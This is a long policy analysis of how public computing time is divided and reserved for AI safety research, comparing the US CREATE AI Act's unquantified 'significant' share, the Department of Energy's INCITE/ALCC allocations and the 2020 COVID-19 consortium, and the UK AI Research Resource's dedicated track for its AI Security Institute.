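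The committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June 2026. According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members adopted Obernolte's substitute by voice vote, along with an amendment to make NAIRR's resources work together technically. The committee's summary describes the substitute's changes as "conforming and technical". Unless someone restored the share in the three days after the draft, this understates the removal of the only guarantee of time for safety. The summary gives no reason for the removal.

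LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), a legislative tracking page, lists no later action on the bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills the committee had cleared that summer had reached the House floor. Obernolte told an industry conference that the pieces of his AI package could become a single bill, eligible for a vote in December. Saxena doesn't name the CREATE AI Act as one of those pieces.

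Heinrich and three other senators introduced a separate version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4441* (2026), on 29 April 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The House and Senate would have to pass identical text before the president could sign it, so senators could still ask for a share for safety. They would be asking a House committee to accept one just after its members had voted unanimously for a bill without it, though some of those members may not have noticed the omission.

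### What an unquantified share requires

If the 2025 clause had become law, an operator that gave no time to safety or any of the other listed topics would have broken it, but other breaches would have been much harder to identify. An operator with a pool of 10 million GPU-hours could plausibly have defended either 5 per cent (500,000 hours) or 25 per cent (2.5 million hours) as significant.

The clause carried no penalty, and a court would have had little to measure compliance against. Members of Congress could have questioned NSF at a hearing or threatened its budget, but they would have needed figures. The bill required annual reports on NAIRR's performance but did not require the operator to report how many hours each topic had received. An independent assessor might have asked for that breakdown.

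A percentage also needs a common unit, which a pool like NAIRR lacks. The bill's list of computing resources included cloud services and a software interface to AI models as well as conventional machines. Suppose the pool consists of 3 million GPU-hours on university supercomputers and $10 million in cloud credits, and safety projects receive 1 million of the supercomputer hours and none of the credits. At $2 per GPU-hour the credits are worth 5 million hours, and safety's share is

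1 ÷ (3 + 5) = 12.5 per cent

At $10 per GPU-hour the credits are worth only 1 million hours, and the share is

1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 25 per cent

An operator could report a larger share for safety by valuing donated credits at a company's list price rather than the discounted price most customers pay. The safety researchers would get the same machine time either way.

The target is also annual, so an operator can meet it without providing time when evaluators need it. Evaluators who need 200,000 GPU-hours in the two weeks before a model's release gain little if the operator only meets the target in December. The priority rule might have helped them more, but it applied only to the ranking of applications and gave nobody the right to interrupt work already under way.

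Too few applications would also be a problem. If the operator treats 20 per cent as significant but good safety projects ask for only 1.2 million of the 2 million hours, it has to decide what to do with the other 800,000. It could lower its standards, decide that 12 per cent is significant after all, or count more projects as safety. The last option is probably the easiest.

### Which projects count as safety

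Whether a project counts toward the safety share depends on its "primary focus", which the 2025 bill did not define. Applicants would describe their own work, the operator would run the review process, and NSF's office would supervise. The bill required a process for auditing research for safety and similar concerns, but a project could pass an audit as harmless without anyone checking whether it belonged in the safety share.

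The examples NSF chose to mark NAIRR's second anniversary show how much the definition matters. The table sorts them first on a narrow reading, which covers only projects mainly about the safety, security or trustworthiness of AI systems, and then on a broad reading, which uses the 2025 clause's reference to the public interest.

| Project described by NSF | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
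| Model that identifies crop pests, weeds and plant diseases | No | Yes |
| Model that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer | No | Yes |
| Study of whether attackers can make AI coding assistants insert malicious code | Yes | Yes |
| Facility for examining the internal computations of language models | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated ropes and knots for testing spatial reasoning | Probably not | Arguable |

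If each project used the same amount of machine time, safety's share would be 40 per cent on the narrow reading and 80 or 100 per cent on the broad one. NSF picked these five as highlights and doesn't give their hours, so the percentages can't be used to estimate safety's share of NAIRR as a whole. But they show that an operator could double the share it reports by switching to the broad reading, without reallocating any machine time.

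Some projects are hard to classify even under the narrow reading. Researchers who can see how a language model processes information may use that knowledge to detect deception or to improve the model. The knot project is an evaluation, since it tests what AI systems can do and where they fail, but its results are meant to guide advances in robotics. A rule based on the researcher's purpose would classify each project differently from a rule based on who is likely to use the results.

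The pilot's first call had the same problem. Its safety-related aims included interpretability, resistance to attack and conformity with "safety guarantees", but also improving the "accuracy, validity, and reliability of model performance" while controlling bias. Better accuracy can make a system safer to rely on, but it is also what most capability researchers are trying to achieve. A team that wanted to build a more accurate coding model could have described its project truthfully and still applied under that last aim, provided it paid some attention to bias.

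Ren and colleagues examined this overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary capability benchmarks, or standard tests, and combined them into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main pattern of variation in a set of scores. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that capability score. Many correlated closely, so a developer could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. Others did not, which suggests that the problem lies in particular benchmarks rather than in safety research as a whole. The models are now old, and the individual correlations may not hold for current systems.

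A reviewer could use the same idea to check whether a project is correctly labeled as safety research. Suppose existing models that score 10 points higher on general capability usually score 8 points higher on some safety benchmark. If a project raises a model's capability by 10 points and its safety score by 9, the capability gain explains about 8 of those 9 points. If the safety score rises by 9 while capability doesn't change, there is much stronger evidence that the project worked on safety.

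This check has serious limits. The scores are available only after the project has used its computing time, so they can inform a decision about renewal but not the first award. Much safety research doesn't try to raise a score. For example, a team may discover a new way to attack coding assistants without changing any model. A correlation also doesn't make an improvement worthless, because people who rely on a model for medical advice benefit from fewer errors whatever the cause. The check is most useful for assessing applicants who promise a safer model and offer a benchmark as proof.

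Publishing the awards might be more effective. The pilot's first call already committed it to posting each supported project's title and abstract and its leader's name and institution. If the operator added the hours and the category it had assigned, outsiders could recalculate the safety share under their own definition. They would still depend on applicants' own abstracts, and a priority rule gives applicants a reason to emphasize safety. The pilot also asked for updates after one and three months and a final report, which a reviewer could compare with what the applicant originally promised.

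### Whether the law should give a number

Leaving the percentage out is defensible. When Heinrich introduced his bill in 2023, the pilot hadn't started, and nobody could know how many safety researchers would apply or how much computing power the donors would provide. An operator required only to give safety a "significant" share could give it 10 per cent in a quiet year and 30 per cent after a serious incident, without going back to Congress. It could also admit that it had too few good applications. A fixed 20 per cent would increase the pressure to relabel other projects as safety work, because the operator would want to hide any shortfall.

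A wrong percentage in the law could also take a long time to correct. The EU needed five and a half months to amend its supercomputing law in 2024. The bipartisan CREATE AI Act had still not passed by September 2026, after more than three years in Congress. If legislators had written 5 per cent into it and then found that evaluators needed 15, the correction might have taken just as long. Meanwhile, an operator short of computing time for other users could treat the 5 per cent as a ceiling.

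The argument for setting a numerical share in law is that it can be enforced. If safety researchers were entitled to 10 per cent of 10 million GPU-hours and received 600,000, they could show that they were 400,000 hours short. They could not prove a specific shortfall if the law promised only a "significant percentage", and new officials could reinterpret that phrase after a change of government. Priorities have already changed between bills. The 2023 bill's first purpose for NAIRR was the development of "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research, while the 2025 bill's was to stimulate cutting-edge research and develop AI capabilities.

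A fixed percentage in the statute seems better if the funder expects the operator to be indifferent to safety, while a vague share seems better if the funder trusts the operator and is unsure about demand. Congress could also require NSF to announce a percentage each year and explain any change, which would give researchers a figure to hold NSF to without fixing it in statute. None of these approaches would have achieved much under the 2025 bill's definition. If medical and agricultural models count because they serve the public interest, an operator could probably meet a 20 per cent target on the day the law took effect without giving safety researchers any extra compute time.

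## US leadership computers and the reallocation for COVID-19

In 2020, researchers wanted to use the US Department of Energy's supercomputers for work on COVID-19, but other users already had claims on all of them. The department had no law reserving time for such a need, of the kind that members of Congress have sought for safety work since 2023. It found the time without cutting the fixed share of its largest programme, because its rules already let officials assign some time at their discretion. A group of agencies, companies and universities started its first project 15 days after IBM and others began discussing the idea.

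### Three programmes on one machine

The department's Office of Science runs two "leadership computing facilities", which house its largest machines for open research. One is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where the main machine is now Frontier. The other is at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which has Aurora. Three programmes divide the time on both:

- INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) gets up to 60 per cent, for very large projects that outside scientists review on merit.
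- The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) gets 30 per cent, for projects of interest to the department. ASCR is the Office of Science's advanced computing division.
- The directors of the two centres get 10 per cent to award at their discretion, often to teams that are preparing their programs for a larger award.

INCITE (2026) gave applicants these figures in April 2026. The ALCC share is a range, which insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) puts at 10 to 30 per cent of each machine for 2026–27.

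INCITE is the slowest of the three. The programme takes proposals once a year, from mid-April to the end of June, announces awards at the end of October and gives winners access to the machines in January (INCITE, 2024). A team whose need arises in July, just after the call closes, gets its first hours about 18 months later. INCITE awards all its time and keeps none in reserve. The centres can take hours back from a project that uses far less than it received, but only after senior managers have talked to its leader.

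ALCC takes back unused time by formula. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than 25 per cent of its allocation by 1 March 2027 will lose half of what remains, and one that has used between 25 and 50 per cent will lose a quarter. A project with 400,000 node-hours (a node-hour is one node used for one hour) would lose 152,000 of its remaining 304,000 if it had used 24 per cent, but 74,000 of its remaining 296,000 if it had used 26 per cent. This gives slow projects a good reason to run jobs before the deadline, even if the work isn't urgent. Project leaders can ask for an exemption.

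### How the shares changed

The department sets the shares by policy and has changed them considerably. INCITE started with 10 per cent of one machine in California, divided among three projects. In 2006 it also received 10 per cent of the Oak Ridge and Argonne machines. A year later its share of those two rose to 80 per cent because the White House budget office asked for more, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *INCITE Report* (2008). The head of the Office of Science held 10 per cent of each facility for discretionary use, and the centre directors held another 10 per cent.

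The advisers' report found that the 80 per cent share had created a conflict. INCITE was meant to serve scientists across the country, but the department's own researchers also depended on it. Programme officers could fund a research project that needed a large machine and then find that INCITE had no time for it. The report recommended reserving a significant part of INCITE's time, but less than half, for the department's own work.

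The department adopted a new policy within 11 months. *ASCR Facility Allocation Policy* (Helland, 2009) set INCITE's share at 60 to 85 per cent and replaced the Office of Science head's reserve with a new programme, ALCC, which would receive 5 to 30 per cent. The associate director in charge of ASCR would set ALCC's percentage after hearing from the centre directors. That official could therefore move up to 25 per cent of a machine between programmes without a new policy.

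Eleven years before the pandemic, ALCC was already designed to allow emergency use. Its purposes included "national needs/priorities", and Helland cited the precedent of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had used the department's machines to calculate storm surges after Hurricane Katrina.

| Period | INCITE | ALCC | Centre directors | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 80% | Did not exist | 10% | 10% for the head of the Office of Science |
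| 2009 policy | 60–85% | 5–30% | Up to 10% | None |
| 2012 | 60% | 30% | 10% | None |
| Summit, 2021 | 60% | 20% | 10% | Up to 10% for the Exascale Computing Project |
| 2026 | Up to 60% | 30% | 10% | None |

The 2012 row comes from White's *INCITE Overview* (2012), which puts the directors' 10 per cent at 270 million core-hours, a unit that counts conventional processor cores. The row for Summit, then Oak Ridge's largest machine, comes from Parete-Koon (2021). The Exascale Computing Project was preparing software for the next generation of machines. Some accounts add its time to the directors' share, which is why that share sometimes appears as 20 per cent.

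ALCC has become less flexible about when researchers can apply. In 2009 they could apply at any time of year. For the year that began in July 2024, they had to send a preliminary proposal by November 2023, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)*. Responding to national emergencies remains one of ALCC's purposes, but the office will not review any request for more than 25 per cent of the available time.

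### Fifteen days in March 2020

By early March 2020 several organisations were already offering computers for COVID-19 research separately. NSF had invited requests on 5 March, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had their own schemes. A researcher had to know about each offer and apply to each owner. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*, who include several of its founders, describe how that changed:

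- 11–12 March: IBM and others in the supercomputing community began to discuss a joint effort, and over the following weekend IBM took the idea to the national laboratories.
- 17 March: IBM approached the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which brought in the Department of Energy and NSF.
- 19 March: The organisers asked the head of XSEDE, the NSF project that came before ACCESS, to handle applications.
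- 22 March: The application system was ready, and the White House announced the consortium.
- 24 March: The first proposal arrived.
- 26 March: The first project started.

The founding members included the two agencies, OSTP, IBM, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NASA, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They agreed to a short statement of intent instead of signing a contract with each other. Each promised to provide computers and expertise free of charge, at its own risk and without liability to the others. A longer agreement would probably have taken months to negotiate.

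Proposals were reviewed in three steps. A panel of scientists judged each one on its likely benefit for the COVID-19 response, its technical feasibility, its need for a supercomputer, the team's experience and the size of the request. A second committee, made up of members who owned the machines, matched approved projects to computers. The host site then put the researchers through its normal approval process, including a user agreement. The organisers had expected this last step to be slow, but host staff gave it priority and typically finished in a day or two.

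XSEDE's software already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year, so using it to collect and review proposals saved the organisers a great deal of work. They still had to write new guidance for applicants.

Applications came quickly at first, with 50 by 15 April and 100 by 9 May. ExecutiveBiz, citing Nextgov, reported 78 approved proposals and 68 running projects on 1 July. By November the consortium had 43 members and more than 90 projects, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020). A year later Brase and colleagues reported a total of over 115 projects, from more than 200 proposals.

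### Where the hours came from

Oak Ridge's accounts differ on which programme supplied the Summit time for COVID-19 projects. In *COVID-19 Efforts at OLCF*, Tourassi (2020) told the department's advisers on 23 April that the laboratory routed all COVID-19 proposals through its director's discretionary programme. By then it had given eight projects more than 1.25 million node-hours on Summit. Parete-Koon's later presentation credits ALCC with the 2,328,000 node-hours that the consortium's 21 Summit projects received in 2020.

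Both accounts can be true. Discretionary time was the only one of the three kinds that the laboratory could award on its own authority and at any time of year, so it was the natural place to start. It was also small. Summit had 4,608 nodes, and in 2020, a leap year, it could deliver at most

4,608 × 8,784 hours = 40.5 million node-hours

The directors' 10 per cent was therefore about 4 million. By late April, COVID-19 projects had been promised nearly a third of that, and the consortium's eventual total would have taken 57 per cent of it. Charging the consortium's hours to ALCC would have left the directors with time for their usual purposes.

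The change of programme was probably easy to arrange, because Barbara Helland, who had presented the 2009 policy, was now the associate director in charge of ASCR and could set ALCC's percentage. She also helped run the consortium that needed the hours, as a member of its first executive committee.

INCITE kept its 60 per cent of computing time, the largest fixed share. Its projects used 22.5 million node-hours on Summit in 2020, or 55 per cent of the theoretical maximum, which is roughly a 60 per cent share after maintenance and idle time. Oak Ridge also reported a share of about 60 per cent for INCITE in both 2019 and 2021. Discretionary time seems to explain how quickly COVID-19 work started at Oak Ridge, and ALCC seems to account for most of its volume.

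There is less evidence from other centres. Argonne dedicated 10 per cent of its Theta machine to COVID-19 work, according to ALCF's *2020 Science Report* (2021). That equals the directors' usual share, but the report doesn't link the two. Berkeley Lab's *NERSC Supports COVID-19 Pandemic Response* (2020) records 2.5 million node-hours on its Cori machine but doesn't name a programme. The companies gave time on their own commercial systems, where the department's percentages didn't apply.

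Some of the capacity was new. Argonne used money from the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law, to add GPUs to Theta. Oak Ridge planned to add 54 nodes with extra memory to Summit, and *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment 2020* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2021) lists "Summit COVID-19 Cabinets" among the year's operational highlights. These nodes would have enlarged Summit by only 1.2 per cent, but they could run jobs that needed more memory than the other nodes had.

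### What the pandemic work displaced

The consortium's 2.33 million node-hours on Summit were just under 6 per cent of the machine's yearly maximum, or about 14 million GPU-hours at six GPUs per node. Most of this time probably came from other ALCC users. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility, announced that 31 ordinary ALCC projects would share 5.87 million node-hours in 2020–21. With the consortium's hours, the total is 8.2 million, or 20 per cent of Summit's yearly maximum, which equals ALCC's share. This suggests that without the pandemic the ordinary projects could have had up to 40 per cent more time. The evidence is inconclusive because the two figures cover different 12-month periods and some of the consortium's hours may have come from time that other projects had left unused.

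Nobody can do even this rough calculation for the whole consortium. Its organisers had no time to connect the members' machines to a common accounting system, and Brase and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore lacked data on use. Awards also don't show how many hours projects used. By 23 April 2020, the eight projects at Oak Ridge had used 287,000 of their 1.25 million node-hours, equivalent to running all of Summit for two and a half days.

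One team screened more than 8,000 compounds against the virus's spike protein, and the wider project led to two compounds in clinical trials. Another simulated the air flow needed to share a ventilator between patients, and applied for emergency authorisation. But Brase and colleagues judge the direct effect on the pandemic to be "mixed", and say that projects closest to patients did worst. Those groups had less experience with supercomputers, limited access to patient data and few links to the people running the medical response, problems that more machine time would not have solved.

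### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

The consortium's founders wanted a permanent version, so that the response to the next emergency would not depend on a week of telephone calls. OSTP asked for public comments in December 2020 and published a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve in October 2021. Brase and colleagues compare the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines commit aircraft to the government for use in a crisis.

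Under the proposal, government bodies, companies and universities would sign agreements before any emergency, covering the urgent release of computing time, extra capacity or repayment of costs, and incentives to take part in years without an emergency. The reserve would also make arrangements with agencies with expertise in likely crises, such as the health agencies that the consortium had involved too late. It would hold regular exercises and have an activation procedure. Once activated, it would choose projects, assign computers and track the results.

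The design addresses most of the problems of 2020. NSF's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* lists similar lessons, including the need for a standing review process, data-sharing agreements made in advance and rules on intellectual property. The main costs would be staff and payments to members. An agreement could let members keep using their machines until an emergency, when they would have to interrupt their own users.

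The reserve seems never to have got beyond planning. Its supporters were asking for it as the emergency that prompted the idea was fading, and a reserve needs money every year, even when there is no emergency. The department can still use ALCC and the directors' time for emergencies, but only on its own machines.

### The Genesis Mission and machines shared with companies

The department paid for Summit, Frontier and Aurora, so it could decide how to divide all their time. In October 2025 it announced a different arrangement, in which the chip company AMD and its partners would help build two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, and Nvidia and Oracle would help build several at Argonne, the largest with 100,000 GPUs. Under the AMD agreement, an official said, the department would host the computers, the companies would supply the machines and capital, and both sides would share the computing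 power. That left open how much each side would get and whether either could take time back from the other.

A month later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The new machines are part of that effort.

The Department of Energy's usual programmes don't yet cover the company-backed machines. INCITE is offering Frontier and Aurora for 2027. The ALCC call for 2026–27 lists those two, an older Argonne machine called Polaris, and Perlmutter at Berkeley. Neither call states what percentage of time on the company-backed machines outside researchers can rely on.

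How the two sides divide the time will affect how much of it the department can reallocate in an emergency. Suppose a company holds half the time on a machine and the department applies its usual 60/30/10 split to the other half. The centre's director would control 5 per cent of the whole machine, and ALCC at most 15. If the directors and ALCC together gave half their time to an emergency, they could supply 20 per cent of a machine the department fully controlled, but only 10 per cent of the shared one. To get more, the department would have to cut INCITE's share or persuade the company to give up time. A clause that let the department buy or borrow the company's hours in an emergency would help, though the company would presumably want the same right over idle government time.

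### If AI safety work suddenly needed the machines

The department could probably find a lot of computing time quickly. In 2024–25 it made 22 million node-hours on Frontier available through ALCC. The consortium's hours on Summit equalled 40 per cent of the ordinary ALCC awards there, and the same proportion on Frontier would be 8.8 million node-hours. The work would have to fit one of ALCC's purposes, such as the department's mission or a national emergency. The centre directors have more freedom and would be the obvious people to ask first, as they were in 2020.

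The 2020 procedure would work fairly well for research on models that anyone can download. Reviewers could assess proposals within days, and researchers could publish their results. Researchers might lose some time adapting their software, because Frontier uses AMD's chips and Aurora uses Intel's, while most AI researchers write for Nvidia's. The review panel would also have a harder job, because it is much less obvious whether a project concerns AI safety than whether it concerns COVID-19, as the argument over the CREATE AI Act's definition shows.

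Testing an unreleased model would be much harder. The tester would need the company's permission, and a copy of the model on a government machine would need strong protection against theft. The consortium could not have offered either. Because it had no formal agreements between its members, it supported only open, publishable work, which Brase and colleagues think made it less useful to private companies. INCITE does allow proprietary research if the user pays the full cost, but applicants have to raise it with the programme's manager before the annual call closes.

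Secure computing also takes preparation. In April 2020 Oak Ridge was still developing a system to process confidential health records on Summit, and the laboratory's security officer was reviewing it. The system would keep the data encrypted until the last moment and store the keys separately. A company might accept a similar system for its model, or it might prefer to let testers use the model on the company's computers. The testers would then need the company's cooperation far more than the department's GPU-hours.

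The companies' interests would be different too. Google, Microsoft and Amazon gave computing time in 2020 to fight a virus, and no result could have embarrassed them. All three now develop or sell AI models, and a safety project might find a serious fault in one of them. A donor could refuse such a project through the matching committee, which included the machines' owners, without having to explain why in public. Testers would therefore have more reason to rely on government-controlled machines.

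Some evaluations would need people with security clearances. To test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, for example, evaluators have to know the correct answers, many of which are classified. The department employs such people at its weapons laboratories, three of which joined the consortium in 2020. But it would have to run the classified parts of an evaluation on separate, secure systems, so free time on Frontier or Aurora would be of little use for those parts. Outside researchers without a clearance might wait months for one, even if the department found them machine time quickly.

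## The UK AI Research Resource and its guaranteed track for safety

The British government has promised to reserve machine time for AI safety on its public AI computers, through a dedicated access track for its own AI Security Institute. No EU or US rule now in force does this. The promise is in a July 2025 policy paper, which ministers can change without a vote in Parliament, and the government has not published how much machine time the track will include.

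### One funder for two machines

The computers belong to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives free computing time to researchers, public bodies and small companies. The larger, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. The government will have invested just over £350 million in the two by 2030, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

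If every chip in Isambard-AI ran all year without a break, the machine would supply

5,448 × 8,760 hours = 47,724,480

or about 47.7 million GPU-hours. One million hours, which is the most that the government's Sovereign AI Unit offered each start-up when its fund opened, is 2.1 per cent of that. Dawn could add about 9 million hours on its different chips. Maintenance lowers both totals, so the percentages in this section slightly understate each award's real share.

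The government pays for Isambard-AI through a grant that runs from October 2023 to December 2029. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description*, a schedule to the grant, lists hardware, site preparation, electricity, security and staff among the costs covered, so a single funder bears both the capital and the operating cost. No other party seems to have bought a right to time on the machine, as EU countries have with EuroHPC's machines, so the government can divide the time much as it likes.

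### From priority access to a dedicated track

AIRR began as a general research facility. An independent review of British computing recommended it in March 2023, as UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* recounts, and the government initially committed £100 million. (UKRI, or UK Research and Innovation, is the country's main public research funder.)

Safety became AIRR's leading purpose in autumn 2023. On 1 November, as an international AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, ministers raised AIRR's budget to £300 million. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost making British AI supercomputing 30 times more powerful* presented AIRR first as a way to find out how to make advanced models safe, and second as a source of "other breakthroughs". The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the risks of these models,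 would have priority access.

A day later the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* repeated the promise of priority. So did *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament that month. None of these documents stated an amount or defined priority, which could have meant a place at the front of the queue, a right to interrupt other users or a quick answer to requests. The Isambard-AI grant also sets no amounts. It lists research that reduces the risks of advanced AI, "particularly AI safety", alongside research by universities and public bodies, without specifying a share for either.

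PoliticsHome reported an expectation that the Institute would also help approve other users' projects on Isambard-AI and could examine the code they ran, though the details had not been settled. In the later calls for proposals, UKRI and the department kept the final decision and did not state any role for the Institute.

Priority access was of little use at first because the computers weren't ready. Ministers had planned to open them in summer 2024. That July, Isambard-AI was still under construction and Dawn had about 400 chips available to early users, according to Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. AIRR launched fully in July 2025.

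By then the government was presenting AIRR mainly as a tool for science and economic growth. In January 2025 it had promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, in a plan to exploit the opportunities of AI. Shortly before the launch, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave academics a week to propose projects for Isambard-AI in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. The list did not include safety, although some safety projects could have counted as fundamental AI research or security.

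### Four claims on the machine time

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set out the present system on 17 July 2025. The department planned to spend over £1 billion to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030. (One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.) It would divide the time between:

- general use, for shorter projects by academics, companies and public bodies, with a simple application
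- mission-driven science, for longer projects in fields that the government chooses
- the AI Security Institute, as the AI Safety Institute had become, for testing models and studying their risks
- the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to back British AI companies and can pass machine time on to them

The Institute and the Unit each decide how to use their own computing time. The Institute therefore doesn't have to persuade an outside panel that a test matters, or reveal in an application which company's model it plans to examine. It can move time from one test to another as soon as its staff agree. It could presumably also lend time to outside safety researchers, though the department did not require that.

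"Dedicated" access may be worth more or less than the "priority" access promised in 2023. Priority puts a team ahead of others, at least in principle, however much time it needs. A dedicated track gives the team an amount of time it can plan around, but may give it no precedence once that time is used up. The department did not say whether the new promise replaced the old one or added to it.

The department also wrote that the allocation model "will not be static" and would adapt to users' needs, advances in AI and new capacity. One of its principles is to act fast in a crisis, such as a public health threat or a security scenario. A newly discovered danger in an AI model would probably count as a security scenario.

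### A guarantee without a number

The Roadmap's sections on allocation give no percentage or number of hours for any track. The government also told Parliament about the dedicated access in a written statement published in July 2025. techUK, a trade association, welcomed the Roadmap but said "more detail is needed" on allocation, including the time for the Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit.

The Institute's share is hard to estimate from published awards. In 2026 the government offered other users up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI through an open call. It has also set aside up to 6 million hours over three years, or 2 million a year, for a group of AI research fellows. If the fellows take all their time on Isambard-AI, the two commitments come to 10 million hours in a year, or 21 per cent of the machine's maximum. The other 79 per cent has to cover the Institute, the start-ups, smaller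 awards, earlier projects and maintenance, so the published figures would be consistent with an Institute share of 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

Outsiders therefore can't check whether the Institute receives what ministers promised, how its share is changing, or whether it uses all its computing time. If some goes unused, other researchers have a reasonable case for borrowing it, but they don't know how much to ask for.

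The size of the track also determines whether the Institute can test a model quickly. If the track were 5 per cent of Isambard-AI, it would provide 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to 272 chips running continuously. An urgent evaluation that needed 200,000 GPU-hours in two weeks would use only a twelfth of that yearly total, but it would occupy 595 chips, more than twice as many as the track provides on average.

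The operator, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, normally discourages such bursts. In its *Resource Management Model*, it tells projects to spread their use evenly over their lifetime, because using a year's allocation in one month would be unfair to others. The centre may make an exception for the Institute.

### What everyone else can apply for

The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) opened the first large call for mission-driven science on 21 November 2025, with a month to apply. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* put the call's budget at 8 million GPU-hours across Dawn and Isambard-AI, so an hour on either machine counted the same despite their different chips.

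The next large call, the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), offered another 8 million hours on Isambard-AI alone and closed on 17 July 2026. Its largest permitted award was 1.4 million hours, enough to run about 320 chips continuously for six months, the shorter of the two permitted periods.

UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* sets separate terms for the fellows' compute time. For start-ups, the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the maximum per company, and Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists the fields that the Unit favours.

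| Route | GPU-hours per project | Budget for the route | Is AI safety a listed field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for first-time users and trials | Up to 10,000 | Not published | No fields listed |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium firms | Up to 20,000 | Not published | No fields listed |
| AI for Science call, 2025 | 200,000 to 1 million | 8 million | No |
| AI open access call, 2026 | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 8 million | No |
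| Turing AI fellows | 500,000 over three years, adjustable | 6 million | No fields listed |
| Sovereign AI start-ups | Up to 1 million at launch | Not published | "Trust & assurance" |
| AI Security Institute | Set by the Institute | Not published | Its whole purpose |

Both large calls favoured materials science, fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and the use of AI for scientific discovery. A safety researcher at a university could apply under the last field, which in the 2026 call included new algorithms and software tools. A team that had built a tool for inspecting a model's internal workings could reasonably argue that its work fit there. But applications were scored partly on fit with the priority fields, and a team whose main aim was to find dangerous behaviour would have had trouble meeting that criterion.

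The review method may have made this harder. Applicants to the 2026 call had to score up to five rival proposals each or lose their own application, so specialists in fusion or medicine may well have judged any safety proposals. UKRI used the scores to sort proposals into three tiers and decided some awards partly by lot.

Non-academic applicants also had to share the cost. They paid nothing for the machine time, but its value could make up only part of a project's total eligible costs, and they had to fund the rest. For small organisations the limit was 70 per cent for feasibility studies and industrial research and 45 per cent for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. Suppose a small firm receives 100,000 GPU-hours worth £2 each, an invented price:

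- Industrial research: £200,000 ÷ 0.70 = £285,700 in total, of which the firm pays at least £85,700
- Experimental development: £200,000 ÷ 0.45 = £444,400 in total, of which the firm pays at least £244,400

Academic organisations were exempt, so an independent safety group outside a university would need to find money for staff or software before it could accept a large award of free machine time.

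### Taking time back from other users

The award terms for both large calls let UKRI and the department pause a project's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They must give as much notice as possible and help to reschedule the work, but the terms set no minimum notice and offer no other compensation.

This is a form of pre-emption that users accept before they start. The US Department of Energy had no comparable arrangement with its largest projects in 2020 and had to find time for COVID-19 research elsewhere. Suppose the projects from the 2026 call use their 8 million hours evenly over a year. If the government paused them all for two weeks, it would free

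8,000,000 × 14 ÷ 365 = 306,849

or about 307,000 GPU-hours. That would cover the urgent 200,000-hour evaluation without touching the start-ups, the fellows or the smaller users. The delay would be annoying for the paused teams but probably not disastrous, since most scientific work can wait two weeks.

The fellows' terms are broader. UKRI monitors their usage and may reassign time that lies idle for long periods. It also states that all use of AIRR is subject to scheduling priorities that reflect government objectives. Taken literally, this includes use by the AI Security Institute. A government that prioritised growth could make the Institute wait while a favoured start-up finished training a model, without changing anyone's allocation.

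Ministers can also buy extra computing time. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) gave small and medium firms one week in July to apply for up to £400,000 of commercial cloud computing per project. At a hypothetical price of £2 per GPU-hour, £400,000 would buy 200,000 GPU-hours. The Institute could do the same for models that anyone can download, but a company might not want its unreleased model on another company's servers.

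### More time for start-ups, and a new home for the Institute

The clearest reallocation of 2026 came in June, when the government doubled the AIRR time available to start-ups that the Sovereign AI Fund supports. According to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), more than 200 applicants had asked for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that if it served nobody else.

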